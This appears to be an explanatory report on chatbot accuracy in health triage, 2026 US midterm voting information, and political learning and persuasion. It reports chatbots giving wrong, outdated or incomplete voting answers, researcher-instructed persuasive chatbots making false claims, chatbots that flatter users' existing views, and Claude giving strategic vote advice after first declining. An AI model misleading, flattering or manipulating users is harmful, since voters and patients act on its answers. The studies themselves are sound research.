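Missing symptoms explain only part of the gap in accuracy between the models and their users. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, so incomplete or confusing conversations lowered the rate by about 26 percentage points. Participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, a further drop of at least 34 points that occurred after the correct condition had already appeared on the screen.

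One reason is that the models mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

This is a real-life version of the discrimination problem found in experiments on single answers. People were more confident on average in their correct decisions about urgency than in their wrong ones, but they had little to help them choose between two plausible conditions in the same reply. Two participants seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

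In one conversation, based on a scenario about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Would newer models do better?

An OpenAI spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the company had withdrawn the version of ChatGPT used in the trial, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions would directly address what happened in the headache conversation, but a sixfold increase could still be small if the old model almost never asked them.

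Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that this will necessarily help users. The effect may differ between the two outcomes they measured, which were choosing the right next step and naming a relevant condition. On their own, the older models chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, so more capable models could give much better advice. But the older models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add little. To help people name the condition, a newer chatbot would have to get more information from them and make its best suggestion easier to recognise.

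Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right next step 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than real people. They named conditions well in different scenarios from the ones where real people did. Scores on medical exam questions were an equally poor guide to how real people performed. Tests without real users, including the 2026 tests of complete questions, therefore probably overstate how well patients will do.

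Made-up scenarios have limits too. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, told *The New York Times* that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to find it in a written description. But pain and fear may make it harder to describe symptoms clearly.

### Chatbots that interview the patient

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested follow-up questions on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four collected more information over several turns. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and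 two chose their own.

Breda and colleagues then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that people reported receiving from a health professional. All four interviewing chatbots did significantly better than the user-led one, with an average improvement of 27.57%. The list included the diagnosis 77.51% of the time when the chatbot asked standard medical questions and 72.07% of the time when it chose its own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

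This is strong evidence that asking questions helps. It fits estimates cited by Breda and colleagues that doctors can make 75% to 80% of diagnoses from the patient's account alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for a stage that most tests skip, before the patient has a well-formed question.

The chatbots also did well in a comparison with doctors. Clinicians read the conversations of 517 participants and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians marked both sets of lists without knowing who had written them. When only one of the two lists for a participant contained the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. However, the clinicians could only read the transcripts, while in person they could have asked their own questions and examined the patient.

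The measure of accuracy is also rather generous. A list of five diagnoses gives the chatbot several chances to be right, and the study counted whatever diagnosis the participant reported as the correct one. Participants could report a diagnosis at the start of the study as well as two weeks later, so some may have already known it when they described their symptoms.

Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot suggested, not what people believed or did afterwards. Follow-up questions can recover a symptom that the user forgot to mention, but they don't by themselves help the user choose among the conditions the chatbot suggests. In the Oxford trial, people struggled to choose from about two conditions, let alone five. A new trial would need to let people use a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and then ask them what they would do.

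### People who can't easily see a doctor

Many people don't have a doctor available when they need advice. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". Swenson and Sanders reported that about four in ten recent users of AI for health in the West Health-Gallup poll of late 2025 wanted help outside normal business hours. About two in ten had no time to make an appointment, and similar shares had felt dismissed by a provider or were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

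For these people, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or nothing at all. The Oxford trial compared chatbots mostly with web searches and found no measurable advantage for the chatbots of 2024. The trial didn't include a group with no source of information, so chatbots may still be better than nothing. The SymptomAI results give some reason to expect newer systems could do better than search, particularly if they ask good questions.

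The type of error matters to someone with limited access to care. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told the Associated Press that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth time off for an appointment. When ChatGPT Health had only a description of symptoms, it sent 95.3% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. When it also had test results, the figure fell to 34.4%, but people at home seldom have them. If it handled her minor complaints the same way, it would save her few appointments.

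A missed emergency can be fatal, so it is a more serious error than a needless referral, which wastes time and money. People without a regular doctor may have no one to tell them that a chatbot was wrong. The AI users who told West Health and Gallup that they had skipped a visit faced this risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT Health gave people less urgent advice when they mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work, but the estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible.

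The case for chatbots is stronger when a mistake is unlikely to delay urgent care. Wilson also used AI to understand her laboratory results after she had seen a specialist. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told the Associated Press that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" because they have used AI. Tests of triage and diagnosis don't measure that benefit. In these cases, a doctor can also still correct a patient's misunderstandings.

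## Voting information: how accurate chatbot answers are

Tests of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 found error rates from 0% to more than a third. Much of that range is due to the tests using different questions and counting different things as errors. Chatbots rarely got the date of the election wrong. They did much worse on candidate lists, exceptions and recently changed rules, and they often left out something the voter needed to know.

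### What counts as an error

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested models from six companies in June 2026. They worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. After consulting current and former election officials, they wrote 15 practical questions for each of ten states. They asked every model each question in English and Spanish, with web search available. Including questions about false claims, they collected 2,400 answers.

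Their best-known figure, 29%, covers only the 900 English answers to practical questions. About 6% of these were wrong, another 6% were out of date, and 16% were right on the main point but incomplete or unclear. The error rate is therefore about 6% if only wrong answers count as errors, 12% if outdated answers also count, and 29% if incomplete or unclear ones do too.

An accurate answer can still leave out information a voter needs. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what identification she needs at the polls, and it correctly lists the documents her state accepts. It doesn't mention that a voter without identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they confirm that she is eligible. She arrives without her wallet, assumes she can't vote, and goes home.

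De la Fuente and colleagues found that some chatbot answers left out provisional ballots, some gave only part of the list of accepted documents, and others explained a procedure without its deadline. Voters may notice a wrong date because it conflicts with something they have seen elsewhere, but nothing in the answer shows them that an exception is missing.

In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the identification answer would count towards the 29% but not towards the 12% they describe as potentially misleading. The 12% is probably too low an estimate of the danger, because under their marking rules an answer was incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. But some of the omitted details were merely useful, so the share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is between 12% and 29%.

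States United would have marked the same answer as accurate, because it judged accuracy by whether any claim was false and recorded completeness separately. In autumn 2025, it asked how to register in six states and when their primary and general elections were. It found at least one false claim in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it repeated those questions and added others on polling places, postal voting, candidates and vote counting. It found no false claims in 402 answers.

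The chatbots probably improved, since the second round included the original questions. But that round covered only three of the six states, and at least 79 of its 402 answers were just lists of links, which made no claims that could be false. Even with no errors in the remaining 323 answers, the true error rate could be nearly 1%.

States United cared most about whether an answer directed voters to their state's election website, and ChatGPT mentioned one in only 39.4% of its answers. It did so in 88.2% of answers about the nearest polling place and 33.6% of answers to other questions. Without a voter's address, a chatbot can't name the nearest polling place, so it has to refer the voter to the official lookup tool. It can answer a question about registration without referring the voter to an official site, and it usually gives no referral.

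### News, fraud claims and voting rules

The highest error rates come from questions that go beyond how to vote. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which has experts evaluate chatbots. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's error rate on those questions was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

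Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure covers more than factual errors. A clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet was enough to count as a flaw, according to *voters are using ai to fact check*, an anchorchange newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts.

Counting every answer with at least one error also penalises long answers. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims would have a 33% chance of containing an error. An answer that explains a political controversy contains many more claims than one that gives a date.

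The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the test in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers posed as people who sympathised with claims about, for example, rigged voting machines, and kept pressing the chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but a third of the answers had a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down.

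De la Fuente and colleagues found similar results for false claims. The models refuted them in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and agreed with them in only 1% and 2%. They did worse on subjects that fact-checkers have covered less. For example, only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covered seven AI products, including Google's AI Overviews, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story.

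The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, gives an error rate of 5.1% for all the voter questions in that study. If that figure is right, chatbots made more errors on logistics than on the other questions. Forum AI's higher rate for news might suggest the opposite, but rates from different studies are a poor guide to which subjects chatbots handle badly.

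| Test | Date | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates | Any false claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | January–February 2026 | The same, plus polling places, postal voting, candidates and counting | Any false claim | 0% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Law) | Published May 2026 | Elections, as part of a test on news | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
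| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Practical questions in English | Wrong or out of date | 12% |
| Brennan Center (Hendrix) | Published August 2026 | False claims about elections | Any factual error | About a third |
| Innovating for the Public Good (Bot Mutiny) | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Wrong or out of date | 13.9% |

The two tests that asked practical questions and counted wrong or outdated answers produced similar results, 12% and 13.9%. These figures are the best available estimate of the average across products. They may be too high for the country as a whole, since De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute.

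### Rules that have changed or have exceptions

Most of the models failed some of the same questions in that test. When the signature on an Arizona postal ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter has a few days to confirm the signature. For 2026, the limit was five calendar days after the election, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days, so a voter who asked a second chatbot would usually have gotten the same wrong answer. The election was on a Tuesday, and a voter who relied on the old limit could have waited until the next Tuesday, two days too late.

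Some outdated answers do less harm than others. For Pennsylvania, every model gave the answer, in at least one language, that officials could reject a postal ballot solely because its envelope had a missing or incorrect date, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who believes the old rule will probably just date the envelope carefully. For Minnesota, many answers still included the old rule that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although a 2024 change in the law allows any adult US citizen to be a witness. These answers could discourage a voter who doesn't know anyone who meets the old requirement.

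The models also gave fuller answers when the question named the rule. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about postal voting, as voters who had never heard of the rule would have to. Only nine of those 36 answers mentioned the digits, and four explained the signature check.

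### Candidates and districts

A list of candidates can be accurate but incomplete. In early 2026, States United found that ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete 44.4% of the time for governor and 42.9% for the other two offices.

Many of the incomplete answers were about Arizona's race for governor. At least nine people had declared their candidacy, more were still filing, and every written answer about the race was incomplete. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United said that chatbots may name the Republican and the Democrat but omit third-party candidates, leading voters to think only two people are running.

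States United calls this a structural weakness because candidate lists change faster than AI systems retrieve them. That explains some omissions while candidates are still filing, but a chatbot could get the current names by searching the state's official list when a user asks. ChatGPT instead relied heavily on Wikipedia, averaging 5.61 Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor.

Chatbots still made serious errors in October, when the candidates were no longer changing much. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Claude listed candidates for Wyoming's state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction as opponents in the US Senate race.

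The guides failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. So about 41% of all guides named the right district and 11% named the wrong one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presents the 48% as an error rate, but voters who get no district have to look it up, while those who get the wrong one are shown candidates they can't vote for.

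Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode did so least often, mainly because they seldom named a district.

Links did not always help voters catch these errors. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a small website's mistake about the county's district and cited the site, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. A voter who opened the link would have found the same mistake. Most guides advised voters to check the information or warned of possible mistakes, but often only after several hundred words.

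### Differences between products and test methods

De la Fuente and colleagues tested the models available for free. The table shows the share of English answers that were accurate and complete, and how much lower that share was in Spanish.

| Model | English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
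| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63–64% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta AI) | 61% | More than 20 |

Each model answered 150 English questions once, so the differences between the top two models and among the bottom four could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance.

In the October study for Innovating for the Public Good, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The other four products did so on about 7% of questions on average, assuming all seven answered the same number. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

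Anthropic replied that the researchers had asked Claude some questions through its API, the interface for software developers, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, because companies give their consumer apps extra instructions that can change an answer, and Claude's app shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting information service. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for every model except Meta's. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the text above it, and the nonprofit's comparison suggests the interface made little difference. Claude also did poorly in the *Washington Post* test, though partly because it named a district more often than some of the other chatbots.

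The same dispute arose over an influential early test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in January 2024, election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions and judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Four of the models didn't mention that people in Nevada can register to vote on election day. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. Companies have long since replaced those models, so the 51% figure doesn't show how accurate today's chatbots are.

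Whether a chatbot searches the web seems to matter more than which interface people use. In the June 2026 test, search was available for every question, but some answers came without sources, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only a third of the answers without sources were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. The models decided when to search, so other differences between the questions may partly explain the low accuracy. A missing source is still a useful warning that voters can see.

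The number of sources a chatbot cites is a much less useful guide to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources of any model and Gemini cited the most, yet these two had the best results. Government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's.

### Answers in Spanish

Across all six models, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish ones were accurate and complete. About two-thirds of that gap came from omissions, and the rest came from wrong or outdated answers, which made up 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so readers couldn't tell from the length that something was missing.

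One of the largest gaps between English and Spanish answers was on the simple question of whether people could vote by mail in a given state. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as answers that confused polling places with county election offices.

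A Spanish speaker who hears from English-speaking friends that a chatbot is reliable may trust it too much, especially if it is Gemini, which was among the best in English but scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish. The friends' recommendation would be more dependable for ChatGPT, since 82% of GPT-5.5's Spanish answers were still correct and complete.

### Google's change from summaries to links

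Google began replacing written summaries with plain links for many election searches on or around 2 February 2026, partway through the second round of tests by States United. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 sources. The new results had nine words of introduction and an average of 9.6 links. Summaries reappeared on some days that month, and searches on other subjects still seemed to get them.

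With the links, voters got more sources and no AI-written claims that they might wrongly believe. The experiment that hid AI summaries from some Google users suggests that voters also had more reason to open a page. But they lost the explanation and any advice about which page to open first.

States United reports that Google's AI had mentioned a state election site in 55.6% of its summaries, and that this fell to 0% after the change. The drop exaggerates the loss because the new lists contained no text that could recommend a site, only links. Lists from private browsing sessions had an average of 1.6 links to state government pages, so many voters could still reach an official page with one click if they recognised it among the other links.

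Google's motives for the change are unclear. When States United asked Google's AI about them, the reply mentioned publishers' concerns, reducing errors and making AI search easier to monetise. The organisation treats this as an admission that commercial interests shaped the change, but a generated reply is very weak evidence of what the company's managers intended. The effect on voters is also unknown, because no one tested whether they reached better conclusions from the summaries or from the links.

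### How far to trust each kind of answer

Voters can generally trust a chatbot that sends them to the official polling place lookup tool, but they shouldn't act on a polling place address it supplies. The 2026 tests don't show how often those addresses are right, and the mistakes about congressional districts suggest that chatbots are poor at matching a voter's address to electoral boundaries.

Chatbots' answers about the date of the general election deserve high trust. Muse Spark gave 4 November instead of 3 November in two answers, but errors this basic were rare. Answers about registration deadlines deserve less trust, because deadlines vary by state and sometimes by registration method. In the October study, 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, so a deadline is worth checking on the state's website.

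Checking matters most when a chatbot's answer gives a voter a reason to wait or give up. A registration deadline that is too late can make her miss the real one, while one that is too early only hurries her when she still has time. If the chatbot says the deadline has passed, she might not try to register, even though she might still be able to vote in a state with election-day registration.

A chatbot's candidate list is good enough for finding names to read about, but not for ruling out other candidates. For that, voters need the official list or a sample ballot for their address. They should also check with the election office when an answer depends on an exception or a recent change, even if several chatbots agree. On claims of widespread fraud, chatbots' overall verdicts have been much more dependable than their supporting details and links.

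## Political knowledge and opinion after using a chatbot or a search engine

In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. Chatbots that researchers had instructed to argue for a candidate or policy changed people's opinions, even though some of the chatbots' claims were false. Voters who ask a chatbot for ballot advice want facts as well as help with a choice. The answer they get depends heavily on how they ask.

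### Use in the British election of 2024

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters conducted in the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024. Of the chatbot users, 32% had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

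That figure probably overestimates how many people used a chatbot to help them vote, because the question covered British current affairs of any kind. When respondents picked their sources of political information from a list, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

Among people who had used chatbots for politics, about 87% considered the information accurate, 62% saw the chatbots as politically neutral, and 47% said the chatbots had influenced their perspective. Nobody checked the answers these people had received, so it is unclear whether the information was accurate or neutral.

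### What people learned

Luettgau and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement, on a 7-point scale, with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Half the statements were true and half were false. Each person researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much answers changed without research.

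Participants' research raised their belief in the true statements and lowered their belief in the false ones, widening the gap between the two by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The gain was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, with an uncertainty interval from −0.09 to 0.13. This interval allows for an advantage of up to about a third of the average gain for search, or up to about half for chatbots.

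Luettgau and colleagues take this as evidence that the two tools are equivalent, because their interval contains the whole range they had set in advance as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. This reasoning is backwards, since the interval would have to fit inside that range to show equivalence. The experiment is good evidence against a large difference, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes to finish their research, compared with 19.8 minutes for search users. The research moved both groups towards progressive views on the four topics by about the same amount, so a leftward shift after using a chatbot isn't enough to show that the chatbot was biased.

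A second experiment, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with one version instructed to support whatever the person already believed and another instructed to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither version measurably changed what people learned.

This result is only partly reassuring, because it averages across people whom the chatbot pushed in opposite directions. Suppose half the users start out wrong, and a flattering chatbot makes all users equally more certain of what they already believe. Average knowledge will not change, but the users who started out wrong will be worse off.

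Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots that mostly lacked web search with a search engine they describe as free of AI, and the tools have also changed since then. They left out models known for a strong political slant. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that led the research, suggests in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is a fair reading of the results for people who look up facts about national issues, but the experiment didn't cover candidates or voting rules.

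American research has had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. They learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident in what they had learned, so there was no sign that ChatGPT made people overconfident compared with search.

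Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to California's November 2024 ballot measures. In the weeks around the election, they randomly gave Californian voters either BallotBot or an ordinary digital voter guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than users of the guide. Less-informed voters also felt that getting information took less effort with BallotBot. These results may not apply to chatbots that draw on the whole web, because BallotBot worked from a single official document.

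Self-reported learning is weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot designed to help voters compare parties typically rated their gain in political understanding 5 out of 7. The odds of reporting a higher gain were 2.42 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used chatbots. Daily users may have asked better questions, but they may also have been more inclined to believe that a chatbot had taught them something.

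Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that chatbots gave people less relevant news and could widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. Their supplementary tests, however, found more partisan bias in Google News than in the chatbot.

### Questions that favour one side

Most of these experiments measured what people learned about topics researchers had chosen, but Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, examined what people chose to ask. They had 115 US adults research universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. One group used a search tool that returned a list of links, another used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For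 each topic, all three tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

| | List of links | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the person's existing view, minus queries against it | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Shift towards that view afterwards (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Sentences for that view in a short essay, minus sentences against it | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
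| Extra agreement with a new article on the person's own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than search engine users did. The 15% difference amounts to only about half a question per person, because people asked about three and a half questions each. One chatbot user complained that American colleges were overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that was the real issue. People are less likely to type an opinion like that into a search box.

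Search users were also selective in the articles they clicked, which a count of queries doesn't capture. They clicked an average of 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that didn't, so about 58% of their clicks went to their own side. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that didn't, so about 60% of their reading time went to their own side. Search users can favour one side when they choose links, while chatbot users have to do more of that through the questions they ask.

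The one-sided questions didn't make people's opinions or essays more one-sided, probably because the chatbot's answers were balanced. But when chatbot users later read two new articles, they preferred the one on their own side more strongly than search users did. The gap in their trust between the two articles was also wider than for search users, but significantly so only for the chatbot with links.

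In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao slanted the chatbot's documents and instructions and compared 223 people, including the chatbot users from the first experiment. The lead of one-sided questions was 42.9% with a chatbot slanted towards the person's existing view and 15.6% with the neutral chatbot. A chatbot slanted against the person's view had almost no effect on the questions (12.3%), but it seemed to make people's essays more balanced.

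People noticed the slant when it went against them, but when it favoured them they rated the chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one, a difference that wasn't significant. Voters' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is fair, especially because ordinary chatbots already tend to agree with their users.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Two papers published in December 2025 tested how far a chatbot can move political opinions when researchers tell it to persuade people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes both. In the *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. The AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and had instructions to be respectful and factual.

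These conversations raised support for the candidate the AI argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

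A 3.9-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 in support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The shift matters for people near the middle of the scale, and few voters in a presidential race are there.

Voters are often less certain about local questions. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. Voters may therefore be easiest to influence on the obscure measures and minor offices they are most likely to want help with.

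*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, while a 200-word message written by the model moved them by 6.9 points. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

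The models were most persuasive when they used facts, or at least claims that looked like facts. Instructing them to supply information made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling, moral appeals and other psychological techniques were less effective. Giving the models personal details about the user increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points.

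### Persuasion and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they tested against professionals, to check 466,769 claims from these conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they had tested would move opinions by an average of 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) would be inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

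Persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions, as the table shows. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
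| Instruction to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Training a chatbot on earlier conversations made its claims more accurate without making it less persuasive. Telling it to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly, and a chatbot could probably persuade people just as well with true claims.

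That is reassuring about what persuasion requires, but less reassuring about whether readers notice false claims. If people had spotted and discounted them, the set-ups with more errors should have been less persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AI is equally persuasive whether it tells the truth or lies. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the instruction to invent information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiments show that people change their minds after conversations that contain falsehoods, but they don't measure how people respond to each claim.

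Lin and colleagues also found errors, even though they had told their AI to be factual. Most claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Voters who heard from both kinds would need to be more sceptical of the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates, but would find no sign of this in the conversations.

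Persuasion also isn't a direct measure of trust, since a person may find an argument convincing without thinking much of its source. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to (Nature Asia, 2025). But trust does affect persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists with people who had a misconception about it, and seeing ChatGPT as politically biased made them less likely to accept the correction. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

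The persuasion experiments show what a campaign could do with its own chatbot, and what a company could do by changing its chatbot's instructions. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. The companies that make the main chatbots train them to avoid taking sides, and most people don't go to them for a political argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that seeking information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of what users did in political exchanges. Outside an experiment, people can also close the app, see opposing messages or ask a friend.

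### Voters who asked for ballot advice

In a poll described by anchorchange, people who had used AI for political information or might do so most often wanted it to summarise news or political topics (44%) or check claims (43%). By 2026, some voters wanted more than information and asked a chatbot for help with their whole ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'*, reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes several of them.

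Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but it declined to say. She then asked it to find respected progressive groups and suggest strategic options, and it described each race and linked to voter guides. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member.

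Claude's first refusal kept it neutral only until the voter reworded her question. Its eventual advice required a forecast as well as a comparison of her values with the candidates' positions, because the best vote for her purpose depended on whether Bass or Raman was more likely to finish behind Pratt. Bass and Raman both advanced, but that doesn't show that the advice was sound, since one vote didn't decide the result.

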